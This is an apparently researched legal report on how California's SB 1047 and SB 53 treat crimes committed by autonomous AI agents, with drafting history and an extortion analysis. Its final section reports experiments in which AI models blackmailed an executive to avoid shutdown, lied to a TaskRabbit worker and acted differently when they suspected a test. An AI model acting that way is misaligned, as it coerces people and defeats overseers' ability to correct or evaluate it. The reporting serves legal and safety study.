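# Which crimes count when an AI acts alone: SB 53's named crimes and SB 1047's reference to the Penal Code

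## What SB 1047 and SB 53 say about an AI that acts on its own

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California Senate bills on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which is milder and relies mainly on disclosure. Both bills deal with rare and very large harms, such as a biological attack, and leave everyday problems like bias or bad advice to other laws.

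In some of these harms a person uses a model as a tool, while in others the model does the damage itself. AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running code, sending messages and moving money without anyone checking each step, and an agent can lie or break things in ways its user never asked for. Criminal law applies to people and companies, so prosecutors can't charge software with theft. Under both bills, the test is instead whether the system's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. This test makes nobody a criminal. It only determines which AI conduct matters under the bill, and the duties that follow are civil duties of the company that developed the model.

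In this report, "autonomous-conduct prong" means the part of each bill that makes this comparison. The two prongs differ most in which crimes count. SB 1047 covers any crime in the Penal Code, California's main criminal statute, that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense (theft by lying). Arson and kidnapping, for example, are in the Penal Code but not on SB 53's list.

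### The clauses side by side

Each bill covers an AI that acts on its own as part of a larger definition. In SB 1047 that definition is "critical harm", and in SB 53 it is "catastrophic risk". The final text of SB 1047 that went to the governor is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The enacted wording of SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

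| | SB 1047: "critical harm" | SB 53: "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion |
| Number of incidents | No limit | "a single incident" |
| Causal link | "caused or materially enabled by" the model, and "resulting from" its conduct | The developer's activity "will materially contribute to" the harm |
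| Human supervision | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Crime test | A Penal Code crime that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or soliciting or aiding one | Murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense |

The harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or money that must be at stake before the kind of conduct matters. SB 53's dollar threshold is twice SB 1047's, and its threshold for people is more exact. SB 1047 doesn't define "mass casualties", so it is hard to know whether 20 deaths would have been enough. SB 53 sets the line at 51 people, counting both deaths and serious injuries. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, omits serious injuries and gives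 the figure as "more than 50 deaths".

SB 53's single-incident condition may matter more than its dollar threshold. If an agent tricked 300,000 people out of $2,000 each, the total of $600 million would be enough for SB 1047 but too little for SB 53. With 600,000 victims, the total would be $1.2 billion, which passes SB 53's threshold only if all the frauds count as one incident. SB 53 doesn't define "incident". One agent carrying out one plan looks like a single incident, while copies of the same model cheating people separately for unconnected users look like many. SB 1047's prong has no such condition. It requires the damage to result from a model "engaging in conduct", and that wording doesn't rule out adding up the damage from many small crimes.

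Under SB 1047 it was enough that a model "materially enabled" a harm, and under SB 53 it is enough that a developer's activity will "materially contribute" to one, even if a careless bank or an unpatched server also contributed. This difference in wording is likely to matter in few cases. A bigger difference is that SB 53 defines a risk, which must be "foreseeable and material", whereas SB 1047 defined a harm. Foreseeability is therefore part of SB 53's definition, while under SB 1047 a similar question would have come up later, in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

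Neither text describes the level of supervision beyond the phrases in the table. If an employee approves an agent's plan each morning and then leaves it alone until evening, supervision is limited, so SB 1047's prong applies. It is arguable whether this counts as "no meaningful" supervision under SB 53, since a developer could say that the morning check was a real one. If a person clicks "approve" on every request without reading any of them, both prongs probably apply, because approval without reading is hard to call meaningful. SB 53 is narrower when a person sees some of what the agent does and could stop it.

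### The crime test

The elements of a crime are the acts, mental state and results that must all be present for someone to have committed it. In theft by false pretense, which SB 53 mentions by name, the thief must make a false claim, know that it is false, and intend the owner to act on it. The owner must then hand over the property because they relied on the claim. If the owner saw through the lie and handed over the property for some other reason, an element is missing and the lie is not theft by false pretense. Applying either bill to an AI agent means checking each element as if the agent were human.

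SB 1047 doesn't list specific crimes, but it counts only Penal Code crimes that require intent, recklessness, or gross negligence. Intent is meaning to do the thing, recklessness is knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and gross negligence is carelessness far beyond an ordinary lapse. The bill therefore excludes crimes that require only ordinary carelessness or no fault at all. It also excludes crimes that California keeps in other codes, as it does with most drug offenses. The conduct must also have resulted in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.

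SB 53 names four crimes instead of setting a general test for which crimes count. It cites no code, which raises the question of whose criminal law defines them. It also omits SB 1047's language on solicitation and aiding. This omission probably matters less than it seems, at least for aiding, since American criminal law generally treats a person who helps with a murder as guilty of the murder.

Mental state is the difficult element to apply to an AI. A human thief intends to keep the money, but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. Some hold that intent needs a mind, and that a language model has no more intent to defraud than the printer that prints the false invoice. Others answer that judges and juries can't see into people's minds either, so they infer intent from what a person did, said and stood to gain, and that an investigator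 can do much the same with an agent's logs. A June 2024 draft from the California Legislature offered a way around the problem by making the comparison with a human "with the necessary mental state", which let the reader assume the intent. The final bill omits those words.

This report assumes from here on that a system's behavior can be treated as meeting a mental-state requirement. The requirement counts as met if the agent's actions and recorded reasoning would convince a court that a person had acted knowingly or intentionally. This assumption is disputed, for the reasons just given, and no court has had to settle it under either bill's wording. The text gives it decent support, though. If no system could meet such a requirement, SB 1047's open reference would cover nothing, since it includes only crimes that have one, and SB 53's list of four crimes would have no effect. Courts try to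 avoid readings that leave a clause without effect, and section 5 of SB 53 calls for liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes".

### Other routes and exclusions

An AI's conduct can fall under either bill without meeting a crime test. SB 1047's definition of critical harm also included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The last category is very broad. It lists no acts and requires no mental state, so a lawyer would have turned to it first for a disaster that fit no other category.

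SB 53 has no catch-all. Its other routes are expert-level help with the same four types of weapon, a "cyberattack" that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The cyberattack route is wider than SB 1047's in one respect, because the target need not be critical infrastructure, though SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". The evasion route could be very wide, because an agent that does serious damage on its own has often escaped someone's control first. But an agent that stays within its permissions and commits a fraud that its owner failed to forbid may not have evaded anyone's control. All of these routes have the same threshold and single-incident condition.

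SB 53 also has exclusions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from:

- information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data)
- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm from the model in combination with other software, where the model did not materially contribute

The first exclusion is mostly about models that answer questions, so it will seldom matter for an agent acting alone. A fourth exclusion, in a separate section, will matter more often. It says that the loss of value of equity is not damage to or loss of property, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value caused by an agent's false press release would not count. The full $5 billion would count if the agent tricked the company's treasurer into wiring it out. Stolen data or cryptocurrency of that value would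 also count, because "property" includes intangible property. An agent that stole the shares themselves is a harder case, since the exclusion is for lost value.

SB 1047 had exclusions much like SB 53's for public information and other software, but none for lost equity value. Because its threshold also referred to "damage" without mentioning property, a large fall in share prices might have passed that threshold.

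### What the definitions trigger

The same AI conduct had very different consequences for a developer under the two bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Before training a covered model, roughly one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down fully and a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney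 general.

If a violation of those duties caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

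SB 53 attaches disclosure requirements to its definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the most duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no specific standards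 for the disclosures.

The named list therefore has most of its effect long before any disaster, when an AI company decides what its risk assessment has to cover. The company can legally leave out any kind of conduct that falls outside both the four crimes and the other routes.

Incident reports are a partial exception. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control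 category has no crime test and no 50-person minimum, so a single injury is enough. It doesn't cover a runaway agent that only destroys property, so the developer has to check that harm against the full definition of catastrophic risk.

### Legal status in late 2026

SB 1047 never became law. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a bill tracker entry, lists it as "Failed", with the veto of September 29, 2024 as the last action. Exactly a year later, the California Governor's Office announced the signing of SB 53 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026.

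The amended definition in New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has the same four crimes and thresholds as SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and it is due to take effect on the same day.

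No federal measure had displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. The Trump administration has tried to displace it through three actions, none of which is a statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, that the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

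The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is the proposal in Congress closest to SB 53's subject. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), its first version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers risk transparency and incident reporting. In November one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the bill as still under revision. If Congress passes something like the first version, California would not need to repeal SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

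SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list leaves out "catastrophic risk", the definition that names the four crimes, so any change to them would have to start with the Legislature. The table gives the wording as of September 2025, and anyone applying it should check the current codes for amendments from the 2026 session.

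With the thresholds set aside, on the supposition that the harm is large enough, there are three questions to put to any kind of AI conduct:

1. Does the named list cover it, with every element of murder, assault, extortion or theft present?
2. Does the open reference cover it, as a Penal Code crime with the right mental state?
3. Does another route cover it, with no need for a crime at all?

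## How the wording went from any Penal Code violation to four named crimes

Senator Wiener and the committees that handled his two bills went through at least six wordings of the crime test between February 2024 and September 2025. The earlier wordings could help courts interpret SB 53, which doesn't define its four crimes, because California courts look at a statute's drafting history when its text is unclear.

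| Version | Crimes that counted | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 7, 2024 | Any violation of the Penal Code | $500 million of damage |
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 | Any violation of the Penal Code that causes bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property | $500 million of damage |
| SB 1047, June 18, 2024 | Serious or violent felonies | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (final) | Penal Code crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
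| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Extortion, theft (including theft by deception), and serious or violent felonies | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 16, 2025 | Murder, assault, extortion and theft (including theft by false pretense), possibly still with serious or violent felonies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | Murder, assault, extortion and theft (including theft by false pretense) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |

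### From any crime to the felony lists

SB 1047 originally covered any Penal Code violation. The text Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to an autonomous model whose conduct "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". It had no mental-state requirement and no minimum seriousness, so it included misdemeanors and the few Penal Code crimes that require only ordinary carelessness, such as the lesser form of vehicular manslaughter.

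Other parts of the definition limited this broad test. The damage had to reach $500 million, and the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The clause did not count deaths, so if a model had killed a thousand people but done little other damage, the case could have qualified only under the bill's catch-all for other threats to public safety.

Legislative staff seem to have read the clause as a general test of criminality. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, paraphrases it as conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human" and leaves out the Penal Code. This paraphrase is broader than the clause, since California keeps some crimes in other codes. The February wording was unchanged in the April 8 version of the bill, the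 California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and when the Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

The wording changed twice in two weeks in the Assembly. The June 5 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added the comparison with a human who had the necessary mental state. It also required the conduct to cause bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property. Suppose an agent phones in false bomb threats that close a dozen airports, and airlines lose $500 million. The agent has done something the Penal Code forbids, so its conduct meets the February test. It probably fails the June 5 test, because the agent has injured nobody and has neither stolen nor broken anything.

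The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a much narrower list of crimes. Its June 18 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has a clause that counts only conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony under the Penal Code". The committee removed the condition about bodily harm and property and added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million.

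The committee gave a single reason for a whole batch of edits, which was "to clarify the bill's scope and requirements". It explained another amendment more fully. The bill had required that a harm be much harder to cause without the model, and the committee objected that an autonomous robot "that goes on a stabbing spree" might escape the bill, since a person can stab people without a model's help. The committee removed that condition and, in the same set of amendments, narrowed the crimes to serious and violent felonies. The shorter list may have been meant to make up for the lost condition, although the committee doesn't connect the two changes. The robot example suggests that its members and staff had physical violence in mind when they thought about an AI acting alone.

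The excerpts that the committee printed from two industry letters don't explain the change either, because they don't mention the crime test. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about vague duties and about liability for what other people do with a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the biggest AI companies.

### What the felony lists cover

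The Penal Code defines violent felonies with a list in section 667.5(c) and serious felonies with a list in section 1192.7(c), and many crimes are on both. Legislators and voters wrote these lists for sentencing and plea bargaining. Under the state's three-strikes law, for instance, a person with two convictions from the lists generally faces 25 years to life for a third. The lists therefore contain the crimes for which Californians most wanted to keep repeat offenders in prison, and they leave out most financial crimes.

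| SB 53's crime | On the violent list? | On the serious list? |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Yes | Yes |
| Assault | Only some kinds, such as assault with intent to commit certain other felonies, or a felony that inflicts great bodily injury | More kinds, including assault with a deadly weapon |
| Extortion | Only as a street-gang felony | Only as a street-gang felony |
| Theft, including theft by false pretense | Only in forceful forms, such as robbery and carjacking | Robbery, carjacking, and grand theft involving a firearm |

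The June 18 draft would therefore have covered murder, the more serious assaults, and very little extortion or theft. Cheating a bank out of $700 million is grand theft, which is a felony, but plain grand theft is on neither list, whatever the amount. An agent that empties accounts over the internet doesn't commit robbery either, because robbery means taking property from someone's person or immediate presence by force or fear. A fraud on that scale could have fallen only under the draft's catch-all, and a bank's loss is a doubtful fit for a category about public safety.

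Extortion could have counted if the demand for money was backed by a threat to kill or badly injure someone, because such a threat can be a serious felony of its own, called a criminal threat. Extortion backed by a threat to publish someone's secrets could have counted only if a street gang was behind it.

The gap for assault is smaller than it looks in the table. Simple assault, a misdemeanor, is on neither list, but an attack that causes mass casualties will usually involve a felony that inflicts great bodily injury, and both lists include felonies of that sort. Both lists are still awkward to apply to an AI. The serious list requires the defendant to have inflicted the injury "personally", which is hard to apply to an agent that causes it remotely, for example by opening a valve. The violent list counts the injury only if prosecutors have charged and proved it. Prosecutors don't charge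 models with crimes, so a court would have had to assume the charge as part of the hypothetical case of a human defendant.

The lists also include crimes that SB 53 does not name, such as arson, kidnapping, setting off explosives and using a weapon of mass destruction. If an agent burned down an oil refinery and nobody was hurt, its conduct would have been a serious or violent felony under the June 18 draft, but it would not be any of the four crimes in SB 53.

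### The final text of SB 1047

By the end of August, the Legislature had replaced the bill's felony lists with the open reference described in the previous section. The final text selected crimes by mental state instead of by seriousness, as the June 18 draft had. Ordinary extortion and theft counted again, because theft requires intent to take the property and extortion requires intent to get something by the threat. Arson and kidnapping still counted.

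This change made a practical difference, although Wiener had agreed in June to keep adjusting the bill's language "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". A developer that could have ignored large-scale fraud under the June 18 clause would have had to plan for it under the August one.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the bill's reference to the Penal Code, so his veto doesn't explain the next change in the crime test.

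### SB 53 in July 2025

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a smaller bill covering whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its early drafts used the term "critical risk" where the law now uses "catastrophic risk". After the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, Wiener added most of the disclosure rules in amendments on July 8. Those amendments contain a different crime test from SB 1047's.

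The July 8 clause is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. It applied to conduct "with limited human intervention" that would be extortion, theft "including theft by deception", or "a serious or violent felony". The last phrase comes from the clause that the same committee had proposed for SB 1047 in June 2024. The lists of serious and violent felonies mostly leave out extortion and theft, so it looks as though someone went back to the earlier wording and added those crimes to fill its two largest gaps. Nobody has confirmed this on the record.

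On July 16 Wiener agreed to further committee amendments that added murder and assault to the clause and changed "deception" to "false pretense". The same amendments probably removed the phrase about serious or violent felonies, and with it arson and kidnapping. The enacted law doesn't contain that phrase, and there would have been no point in naming murder next to it, because murder is already on both felony lists.

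The change from "deception" to "false pretense" may have narrowed the clause slightly. "Theft by deception" is a broad offense in the Model Penal Code, a template many states have drawn on, and can include failing to correct a false impression the thief created. "False pretense" is the older common-law term and the usual one in California. The committee listed the edit under "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", so it may only have meant to match local usage.

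### The reasons on record

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why SB 53 covers AI systems that commit crimes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what older technology, such as a search engine, already made possible. The July 8 draft of SB 53 had four "dangerous capabilities": help with weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime and evading control. The committee argued that all four met the marginal risk standard because, before frontier models, each "would have required expert-level knowledge".

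That argument works for nerve agents and large cyberattacks, but it works badly for the crime clause because people don't need expert help to commit assault or robbery. The committee gave a better argument a few lines later, writing that frontier models can operate with little or no human prompting and can therefore commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technology could not. This is a good reason to have an autonomous-conduct prong, but it doesn't help decide which crimes belong in it.

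The committee didn't explain in its analysis why the clause includes murder, assault, extortion and theft but not arson, kidnapping or sabotage. Wiener didn't discuss the crimes in his statement for the hearing. The risks he quoted from the working group's report were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which match SB 53's other routes much better than they match the four crimes. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote in support that the bill followed the working group's recommendations and praised the "tightly defined" list of incidents that companies would have to report, but it didn't discuss the crimes either.

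Some of the committee's background evidence could support including extortion and theft. The analysis mentions cloned voices in financial scams. It also describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. In another test it cites, a Claude model from Anthropic blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee used this evidence to show that frontier models carry risks in general, and never linked it to the wording of the crime clause. The committee had no example of a model attacking a person.

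The strongest evidence about what legislators wanted comes from an opponent. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of technology trade groups, asked for a definition of catastrophic risk that would leave out six things:

- blackmail
- theft by deception
- cyber threats
- publicly available data
- contributions to a harm that are not material
- "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations

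The Chamber argued that a safety protocol is more effective when it concentrates on fewer risks. It also complained that the draft was contradictory because it referred to both a single incident and a "scheme, or course of conduct".

The enacted law's exclusions at least partly meet the letter's last three requests, and, also in line with the letter, the law refers only to a single incident. But it still covers extortion, theft by lying and cyberattacks. The record doesn't show that the letter caused any of the later changes, but it does show that legislators had a written request to drop blackmail and fraud and passed a law that includes both. If a company argued that SB 53's "extortion" or "theft" was never meant to cover an AI's lies and threats, this history would weaken that argument.

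Convenience may explain the rest. An engineer at an AI company can read the names of four crimes and know roughly what to test for, whereas the list of violent felonies has about two dozen entries and the list of serious felonies more than forty, many of them cross-references to other sections. This is a guess about motive, and a short list could still have included arson, which would have added only one word.

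### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act first followed SB 1047's approach, referring to the state's penal law instead of naming crimes. The bill that both houses passed in June 2025 counted crimes in that law that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the RAISE Act with SB 53 and wrote that the two bills "similarly define" the risks they cover. It didn't mention that the New York bill counted many more crimes. In March 2026 New York replaced the reference to its penal law with SB 53's list.

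Illinois legislators used both approaches in separate bills. House Bill 3506 referred to the state's Criminal Code, as an early version of the RAISE Act did with New York's penal law. Senate Bill 315 used SB 53's list of crimes.

Legislators in another state, such as New York, would have to replace SB 1047's reference to California's Penal Code with one to their own law, but they could easily copy SB 53's list of named crimes unchanged. The copied terms don't always match local law, however. New York's penal law has no general crime called theft, and most of what SB 53 means by the word is called larceny there.

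## Blackmail and other pressure by AI agents

When the Legislature passed SB 53, experiments had given stronger evidence that AI might commit extortion than any of the other three crimes on the bill's list. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models threatened to reveal an executive's affair if he went ahead with shutting them down. However, the models asked for no money, and California defines extortion as obtaining something. In 2026, AI agents also pressured real people without threatening them, which SB 53's list probably doesn't cover.

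### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's researchers and outside collaborators tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model could read a simulated company's email and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, Claude wrote to him that the board and others would receive details of the affair if he went ahead, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

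Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each sent threats in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The Decoder points out that the figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test.

The researchers also varied the scenario to find out what set off the threats. The prospect of replacement by a newer model was enough to trigger them, even when the newer model had the same goals. According to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the models did not misbehave when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict between its goals and the company's. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage only cut the blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37 percent.

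These situations were artificial, and the researchers had seen no such behavior in real use. They had left out ordinary safeguards, such as a person or a second program checking the agent's messages. But the tests may also have understated the problem. Claude sent threats in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. A model that is good at recognizing tests could therefore get a low score and still be dangerous.

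That is a reason for caution about the 2026 results, which look much better for some developers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Training on scenarios very similar to the test only lowered the average rate of misconduct on three related tests from 22 percent to 15 percent. Rewriting the training answers to include reasoning about values and ethics lowered it to 3 percent.

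Anthropic had earlier declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic as saying it did not trust the test "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" it imitates. The model's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in those situations.

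*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent rerun with 22 models from nine developers and 100 runs per condition. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never sent threats, even when told that all strategies were acceptable. Models from Google and DeepSeek still sent them.

| Model | Anthropic's experiments (2025) | Independent rerun (2026) |
|---|---|---|
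| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored zero, but it identified the scenario as a test in its answers, so the same doubt about test awareness applies. With safety instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell but was still 64 percent.

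A developer whose model sends threats in nine runs out of ten would have trouble calling blackmail unforeseeable under SB 53. It could more plausibly argue that the risk isn't material, because a model can blackmail an executive without causing anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose catastrophic risks.

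### The elements of extortion

California *Penal Code section 518* defines extortion as obtaining "property or other consideration from another, with his or her consent", or an official act from a public officer, through a wrongful use of force or fear. Section 519 lists the kinds of threat that count, including threats to injure someone unlawfully, to accuse them of a crime or to expose a secret about them.

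The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1830. Extortion by Threat or Force* (2025), the standard instruction that judges read to juries, has four elements:

1. The defendant used force or made one of the listed threats.
2. The defendant intended the force or fear to make the other person agree to hand over money, property or something else of value, or to do an official act.
3. The other person agreed because of the force or threat.
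4. The other person then handed it over or did the act.

Claude's message to the executive easily meets the first element. A "secret" in the instruction is a fact that is unknown to the public or to someone who might be interested, and so harmful that the person would probably pay to keep it hidden. A hidden affair fits this definition. Telling people about an affair is normally legal, but using the secret to get something is still a crime. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but emailed the executive's wife, falsely claiming that company policy required it to notify her. A human who did that would not have committed extortion, because they asked for nothing.

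There is also good evidence for the second element, if an agent's recorded reasoning can establish intent. In its reasoning, GPT-4.5 wrote that its best move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation" (Kyle is the executive). Grok 3 Beta called the same plan "risky and unethical" in its reasoning, then recommended it. A sincere belief that the executive was wrong to replace the model would make no difference, because California law doesn't accept good faith as a defense to extortion, even from someone collecting a genuine debt.

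The other two elements depend on the executive. He must give in, and the threat must be the controlling reason. If he cancels the shutdown because the replacement model is late, the extortion is not complete. He must also give up "property or other consideration", and it isn't obvious that a canceled shutdown counts as either.

### Is staying switched on something of value?

Section 518 defines "consideration" as "anything of value", and continued operation has value in an ordinary sense. The company pays for the electricity and computing power the model uses and loses the benefit of the replacement it had planned.

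A developer's lawyer could argue that "consideration" covers only things involving sexual conduct or intimate images. Those are the two examples that follow the definition, and the Judicial Council's instruction has a bracket that limits "anything of value" to things involving one or the other. The Legislature added "consideration" to the section in 2017, through *CA SB500*, and the lawyer could say it was dealing with people who extort sexual favors and wasn't thinking of things like servers. The text weighs against this reading, because "including" normally introduces examples and "anything" is a very broad word. The bracket is optional, so the instruction doesn't settle the point.

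The word "property" may be enough even without the 2017 amendment. In *The People v. Fisher* (2013), a California Court of Appeal case, a man applying for a job at a towing company gave the owner a letter threatening to ruin the paint on customers' cars with sandpaper if he wasn't hired. He argued on appeal that a job isn't property. The court disagreed, holding that property "includes a business owner's right to determine whom to employ".

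A company's right to decide which software runs on its computers is hard to distinguish from that. Both involve a business's control over its own operations, and in both cases the threat is meant to force a choice the business would not otherwise make. Fisher wanted a new job and the models were trying to keep one they had, but this difference seems minor.

*Fisher* also drew on cases about other intangible things:

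- the PIN for a bank account, in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Kozlowski* (2002)
- the right to pursue a protest with the alcohol licensing agency, in a 1978 case
- the right to pursue an appeal in court, in a case from 1881

The cases about the protest and the appeal are especially useful because each involved a right to continue with something, and an executive who cancels a shutdown gives up the same sort of right. A short delay might also be enough. In *People v. Zhu* (2015), the California Court of Appeal upheld extortion convictions where the victims had agreed to hand over their valuables only temporarily. *Zhu* is unpublished, so lawyers can't cite it in a California court, but it relies on a published case from 1919.

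The main objection is that the model doesn't "obtain" anything. Fisher would have received wages, whereas a model can't own property. SB 53 partly meets this objection because its test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed the crime, and a human can own property. But applying that test requires deciding what the human equivalent of a shutdown is. If it's dismissal, the model is like an employee who blackmails the boss to keep a job, and *Fisher* is closely relevant. If it's death, the model is more like someone who blackmails a would-be killer, and a court might well excuse that person. Dismissal is the better comparison because the executive's decision to replace the software was lawful, and the human version should keep that fact.

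A California court would therefore probably treat a successful threat of this kind as extortion, though no court has considered one involving software. The result may differ under federal law or in other states.

Under SB 53, it may be unnecessary to decide whether a canceled shutdown is property. An agent that stays on by blackmailing the person who was about to switch it off has arguably been "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and that provision doesn't require a crime. SB 1047 had no such provision, so a developer would have had to settle the property question or fall back on the bill's catch-all for other grave harms.

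The difficulty arises only when an agent demands something with no obvious monetary value. If an agent threatens a supplier to get a $3 million discount for its user and the supplier gives in, every element of the crime is present.

### Threats that fail

The blackmail rates count threats, whether or not the executive gave in. Section 518 requires someone to obtain something, so a person who sends a blackmail letter and gets nothing has not committed extortion under that section, but two other sections apply.

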